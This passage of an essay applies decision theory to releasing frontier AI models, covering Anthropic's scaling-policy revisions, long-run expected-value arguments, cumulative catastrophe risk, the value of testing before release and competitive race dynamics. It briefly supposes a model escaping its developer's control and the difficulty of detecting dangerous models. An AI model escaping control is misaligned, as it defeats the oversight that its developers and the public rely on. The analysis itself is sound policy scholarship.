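The same flexibility allows a company to change a threshold as a model approaches it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, while Obsolete accused the company of backpedalling on its commitments around the time of the release. In 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and reworded the one for automated AI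 research, which now concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress in overall abilities. A few months later METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was much of the reason, WPXI reports. METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which uses a different baseline and a broader measure, but it does show that the threshold's exact wording has begun to matter.

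The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes "significant responsibility" for the rewriting, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that it had committed to stopping even if other developers did not. A critic replies in the comments that the old text read as unconditional, and that a conditional promise should have been written as one.

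The critic seems right about the text, and this matters for the decision. A threshold can constrain a company only if the company commits to it before knowing which models will cross it, just as a developer should choose alpha before seeing the test results. A promise that the company can rewrite is still useful as a public statement of intent, and outsiders can at least see the changes, since Anthropic lists the current and earlier versions of its policy on its website and logs what changed. But such a promise constrains the company least when the company has the most to lose by keeping it.

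Outside reviewers could reduce the problem without taking over the decision. Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers requires the Trust's approval. thezvi reports that METR questioned the methods of one such report while agreeing that the risk was low. Such reviewers can tell the public whether a company has applied its thresholds honestly, but they cannot change a threshold that is too high.

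## Rules for a choice made once

A company's safety policy covers every model it trains, but each decision rule discussed so far judges a single release. Much of expected value's reputation comes from casinos and insurers, which make the same kind of bet thousands of times and can survive losing any one of them. A developer that might cause an irreversible catastrophe makes far fewer bets and could not recover from losing one, so it needs another reason to average outcomes, or a different rule.

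### The long-run argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a version of the long-run argument that William Feller gave in 1968. By the law of large numbers, if someone makes the same bet many times and the results are independent, the average result per bet is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Someone who always picks the bet with the highest expected value will therefore almost certainly do best in the long run.

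Suppose the developer releases one model after another to everyone, each with a 0.5% probability of being dangerous, and can absorb every loss of 10,000. Each release is worth 49.5 on average, but the actual results can stay far from that average for many releases. After 100 releases the developer has only a 61% chance of being ahead, because one catastrophe outweighs the gains from the other 99. After 1,000 releases the chance is about 97%.

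No company will release 1,000 comparable models. Because an irreversible catastrophe would end the series, the developer would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the thousandth release. The average over 1,000 releases is still correct, but the developer will almost certainly never receive it.

In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tries to extend the argument to choices that people make only once. He points out that the decisions in the series don't have to be alike. A person chooses a career once and a house perhaps twice, but makes thousands of decisions in all, and their total value tends towards the sum of their expected values. This works only if no decision has vastly higher stakes than the rest, because such a decision would determine almost the whole total. Schwarz finds that assumption fairly realistic, and it probably is for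 most people's lives, but it fails for a release that could cause a catastrophe.

The conflict is starkest in a gamble that *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, credits to the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of ending the world, so each press raises expected happiness by 2%. After ten presses, expected happiness is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that the world still exists is 0.12%. A defender of expected value can keep the rule and still decline to press the button, by valuing a doubling of happiness less than the survival of what already exists.

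### Arguments that need no repetition

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people who rely on the long run misunderstand it. He had offered his lunch companions a coin-toss bet that paid $200 if they won and cost $100 if they lost. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead.

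In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson proves that this pair of choices is inconsistent for anyone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, such a person would rather skip the 100th. Knowing that, he would also skip the 99th, and so on back to the first. The colleague had considered the probability of a loss but ignored its size, which could reach $10,000.

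The proof assumes expected utility, so it gives no reason to adopt that rule. But it shows that the rule doesn't depend on repetition. If a release is a bad bet at every point in a series, making more releases doesn't turn them into good bets.

Samuelson also considers the rule that his colleague seemed to be using, which is to choose whatever will more probably leave you better off. In the release example, this favours wide release over withholding whenever p is below 50%, even if the loss is a million. A manager who argues that the model will most likely be fine is using the same rule. Samuelson shows that it can also go in circles. Take three prospects:

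- X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss.
- Y brings nothing.
- Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain.

X beats Y, and Y beats Z. But Z also beats X, because Z does better unless the small gain and the small loss both occur, and the probability of that is just over a quarter.

The other main argument for expected utility starts from axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms apply equally to single and repeated lotteries.

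The theorem also changes what the numbers mean. On this reading, a loss of 10,000 means that the decider would be indifferent between wide release and withholding if p were 0.99%. Suppose she knows that p is 0.5% and still withholds rather than releasing widely, because a catastrophe could never be put right. She hasn't broken any axiom. Her choice shows that the loss is more than 19,900 to her, on a scale where a safe release is worth 100. Fear of an irreversible outcome is therefore counted in the size of the loss and doesn't change the rule.

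This is a good answer for someone who knows p, but von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in their lotteries as given. Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences, but it requires preferences among some very strange options. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that Savage assumes that for any outcome there is an act that would produce it in every state. One such act would bring total bliss to everyone even if a meteor had wiped out the human race. Preferences among acts like that are a weak basis for a probability of extinction.

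Repeated gambles also pose a problem for critics of expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of risk avoidance that gives bad outcomes extra weight. In one version, a gamble is worth the average of the worse of two independent tries. Samuelson's colleague would then value the single bet at −$25 and the hundred bets at about $4,005, so it makes sense for him to refuse the first and accept the second. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, replies that every small gamble is part of a lifelong series. A person who judged the series as a whole would take nearly every favourable small gamble, as expected utility recommends, so Buchak's theory would make little practical difference.

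Thoma's argument concerns small stakes. With p at 0.5%, Buchak's rule favours limited release, as doubling the probability of catastrophe did earlier. If the developer judged a series of such releases together, the rule would favour wide release only once there were roughly 600 of them, and the developer should expect three catastrophes in a series that long. A developer planning a few dozen releases would still have reason to be cautious.

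### Twenty releases judged one at a time

Treating each release as a separate decision can also be a mistake because the risk accumulates. If each release has the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe after n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Releases | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22.6% |
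| 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22.2% | 92.3% |

Twenty releases that each carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe together carry a 9.5% chance. A regulator that blocks any release with a probability above 1% would allow all twenty, although it would block a single release at 9.5%. To keep the total for twenty releases below 1%, it would have to block any release above 0.05%. It would also have to count other companies' releases, because five companies with twenty releases each at 0.5% would bring the total to 39%.

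Accumulated risk makes much less difference under expected value. Twenty wide releases are worth 944 on average if the first catastrophe ends the series, so a developer who accepts a 0.5% risk of catastrophe from one release will also accept a 9.5% risk from twenty. Anyone who finds the 0.5% acceptable but the 9.5% shocking has reason to question the figure of 10,000 for the loss.

Someone who maximizes expected utility may accept a single bet but refuse a series of them. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) studies people who become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. With one standard degree of risk aversion, a person needs at least $401 in wealth to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Whelan concludes that people can't judge combined risks as a series of separate decisions. Conversely, *Adding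 Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that some expected-utility maximizers who refuse a single good bet will accept a long series of them. Whelan notes that this requires a limit on how much utility losses can take away and no limit on how much gains can add.

The 9.5% figure assumes that the risks of the releases are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all the company's models share a flaw that makes each one 5% likely to cause a catastrophe, and that otherwise they are all harmless. Each release still has a 0.5% probability of catastrophe on the initial evidence, but the probability of at least one catastrophe in twenty releases is 6.4%. Each uneventful release would also be slight evidence against the flaw.

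Samuelson explains that an insurer lowers the risk to each of its owners by dividing the risk from the same ships among more owners. Insuring twice as many ships also doubles the most the company can lose. The risk of a catastrophe that affects everyone can't be spread this way, because there is nobody else to share the loss.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

In 1974 two papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and one by Claude Henry, used the example of undeveloped land to show why a decision-maker should be more careful about steps that cannot be reversed. A government that preserves a valley can still build there if it later learns that few people care about it, but a government that builds cannot restore the valley if it later learns that it was precious. The chance of learning more therefore adds to the value of preserving the valley, and a government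 that ignores this will build too soon. The abstract of Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) concludes that efficient policy in such cases will generally involve some restriction of the activity.

The added value of keeping a choice open is called quasi-option value. It is different from risk aversion, because a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes should count it too. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) measures it as the value of future information if one keeps the choice open, minus the value of that information if one doesn't.

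Suppose the developer can only release widely or withhold, and p is 1%. Immediate wide release is worth −1, so the developer withholds and gets 0. If it could release after a delay that cut the value of a safe model to 80, but learned nothing in the meantime, release would be worth −20.8 and it would still withhold. If it could instead use the delay to run a test that catches a dangerous model nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm, it would release when the test found nothing, and the expected value would rise to 69.2. The information is therefore worth 69.2 to a developer that has waited, but nothing to one that has already let people download the model.

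The argument depends on several conditions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance, and that the size of any gain is an empirical question. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade present benefits for future ones.

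The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann assume that it arrives with time or from separate research, regardless of what the decider does. Gan cites economic models of AI that differ on this point. In one by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a technology's risks over time and adopts it gradually. In one by Joshua Gans, people learn from using the technology, which generally favours adopting it faster. Developers learn in both ways, since laboratory tests can't show everything users will do. This is an argument for limited or staged release, provided the danger would appear on a small scale first.

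Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann studied a lake that polluters keep contaminating while the authorities wait. Past a certain point, the trout may never come back because another species has replaced them. In Gan's model of a laboratory, part of the danger builds up with each month that an AI model is in use, so slowing down adds to it. Another part comes from training a stronger AI model and is the same at any speed.

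### Adding a test to the release example

The developer can now wait, test the model and release it if the test finds nothing. This is worth 80 if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the test misses the danger one time in ten, and the average loss is 1,000. Limited release also loses 1,000 if the model is dangerous but is worth only 40 if it is safe, so waiting has the higher expected value at every p below 100%.

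| | Wide release | Limited release | Withholding | Wait, test, release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.1% | 89.9 | 39.0 | 0 | 78.9 |
| Expected value at 1% | −1.0 | 29.6 | 0 | 69.2 |
| Expected value at 5% | −405 | −12 | 0 | 26 |
| Largest regret | 431 | 50.9 | 89.9 | 11.0 |

Waiting has the highest expected value unless p is below 0.22%. Over the range from 0.1% to 5%, maximin favours it because its lowest expected value, 26, is higher than any other option's, and minimax regret favours it because its largest regret, 11, is the smallest. Alpha-maxmin favours it for any alpha above 0.025. The rules now almost all agree. They recommended three different things when the developer had three options, largely because none of those options did reasonably well at both ends of the range.

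Wald's original maximin is the exception. The test can miss a dangerous model, so the worst outcome of waiting is still −10,000, and a developer who considers only worst outcomes withholds the model.

The result depends on the quality of the test. When p is 5%, waiting is worth more than zero only if the test catches at least 85% of dangerous models. Below that rate, maximin favours withholding. Minimax regret favours waiting down to a detection rate of about 75%, and limited release below that. False alarms matter less. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, it could wrongly stop a third of safe ones and waiting would still be worth slightly more than zero at the same p.

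Proving that a test is good enough may be the hardest part. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 85% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to try it on 19 such models, and it would have to catch every one. Nobody has 19 known dangerous models of the kind that matters. Researchers can build models with deliberate flaws, but these may be easier to find than flaws that arose by accident. If the detection rate could be as low as 50%, waiting could be worth −174, and maximin would no longer favor it. A delay without a stated test, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, can't be valued in this way.

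### Plans that reverse themselves

A plan to wait for a test result and then act on it depends on the developer carrying it out. A developer who uses a single probability and updates it in the standard way always will, and she never loses by looking at free information, since she can ignore it. A developer who applies maximin to a range of probabilities may abandon the plan, and may be worse off for having looked.

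Suppose evaluators know that exactly 0.5% of models like this one are dangerous. A free scan of internal workings shows pattern A in half of all such models and pattern B in the other half, but nobody knows which pattern the dangerous models show. If they all show A, a model with pattern A has a 1% probability of being dangerous. If they all show B, the probability is 0%. The same reasoning applies to a model with pattern B, so whichever pattern the scan shows, the probability changes from exactly 0.5% to a range from 0% to 1%. Statisticians call this widening dilation.

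Before the scan, a maximin developer chooses wide release, which is worth 49.5 against 34.8 for limited release. After the scan, the lowest expected value is −1 for wide release and 29.6 for limited release, so the developer restricts access. It knows beforehand that it will restrict access whatever the scan shows. Judged before the scan, seeing the result therefore lowers the value of its choice from 49.5 to 34.8. The developer would refuse the scan even though it is free, and would give up as much as 14.7 units to avoid seeing the result. An alpha-maxmin developer with an alpha above 0.66 has the same problem.

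Someone with a single probability would gain from the scan. If she thought that models with pattern A had a 0.7% chance of being dangerous and those with pattern B a 0.3% chance, she would restrict access after A and release widely after B. That plan is worth 51.2, which is 1.7 more than releasing without the scan.

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition under which a maximin decider never reverses a plan. The set of probabilities must include every combination of a possible belief about danger given A with a possible belief about danger given B. In the example, the evidence rules out most of these combinations, because a 1% danger given A implies 0% given B. To meet the condition, the developer would also have to allow 1% given both patterns, and 0% given both. Its range before the scan would then be 0% to 1%, so it would restrict access from the start.

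This restores consistency but has two serious drawbacks. The developer has to ignore its knowledge that the average is 0.5%. The range also depends on which tests the developer expects to run, and in what order, although it was supposed to express the evidence about the model.

A decision-maker can instead make the best plan at the outset and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Thoma reports that many critics of expected utility defend resolute choice. The developer would look at the scan and release widely as planned. *Why you must maximize expected utility* accepts that this may protect a person from being exploited, but doubts that having had a chance to decide at 11:59 can change which of two plans is better at 12:01. Elga made a similar complaint about his pair of bets. A company also faces a practical difficulty, because it can revise its own commitments after seeing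 the result.

Under minimax regret, the developer keeps to its plan in this example, because after either pattern the largest regret is 30.6 for wide release and 60 for limited release. But minimax regret can also reverse a plan, because its ranking depends on which options are available. In the earlier example with open release, a new law prohibiting open release would switch the developer from wide release to withholding.

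These reversals are a serious defect in a general theory of rationality, but they seem less damaging for the release decision. For most safety tests, developers know that a dangerous model is more likely to fail than a safe one, so a pass lowers both ends of the range and a fail raises both. Dilation is mainly a risk when developers look at signals that nobody can yet interpret, which some research on the inner workings of models may produce.

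### When a rival would release anyway

So far, withholding has been worth 0 even when the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that a rival is about to release a similar model, which will cause a loss of 8,000 if the developer's model is dangerous and is withheld. Withholding is now worth −8,000p. It breaks even with wide release when 100 − 10,100p = −8,000p, so the break-even probability rises from 0.99% to 4.76%.

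| | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 89.9 | −405 | 5 |
| Withholding | −8 | −400 | 97.9 |

If these are the only two options, minimax regret now favours wide release by a large margin. Maximin still favours withholding, but by only 5 units. Alpha-maxmin favours release unless alpha is above 0.95. If limited release is also possible and would add 200 to the rival's 8,000, maximin favours it, with a worst case of −372. Minimax regret still favours wide release.

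These figures assume that the two models would cause the same harm, so that the developer's release adds only 2,000 to it. That is plausible if both would give the same criminals the same help, but much less so if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, because the rival's model might escape whether or not this one does. The danger from the rival's model would then lower the value of releasing and withholding equally, and the break-even probability would go back to 0.99%. A developer that cites competition as a reason to release should therefore say which harm its restraint would fail to prevent.

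In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) studies the extreme case, in which a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally whoever causes it. In the release example, this raises the loss under withholding from 8,000 to 10,000. Wide release then beats withholding by 100(1 − p), however likely the danger is. Multiplying the catastrophic loss by ten doesn't change this difference, because the loss is the same under both choices. At a p of 5%, the developer releases even though that is worth −405, because withholding is worth −500. Tan calls the conditions under which rational competitors act like this the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

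Waiting loses its value in the same way. If the rival's loss is 8,000, waiting to test is still the best option under maximin and minimax regret, but it beats wide release on expected value only if p is above 1.1%, up from 0.22%. If the rival's loss is 10,000, catching the danger prevents no loss, and waiting is worse than wide release at every p. Gan's 12-month limit on delays is a milder way to model the rival and leaves time for some testing.

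Tan proposes making the developer who causes the harm pay for it, or sharing the winner's profits with the loser. In the extreme case, a penalty of 10,000 on whoever releases a dangerous model would bring the break-even probability back to 0.99%. In Tan's own two-player model, the penalty must be twice the catastrophe's cost. Tan concedes that nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. The threat might still deter a developer beforehand.

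The argument is weak in assuming that the rival will go ahead regardless. Tan discusses a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that finds mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, while in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. Real developers may be somewhere in between. With a rival's loss of 8,000 and only the two options, minimax regret favours wide release if the rival is more than about 77% likely to release. A developer that could lower that likelihood to 70%, through its own restraint or an agreement with the rival, would have reason to withhold.
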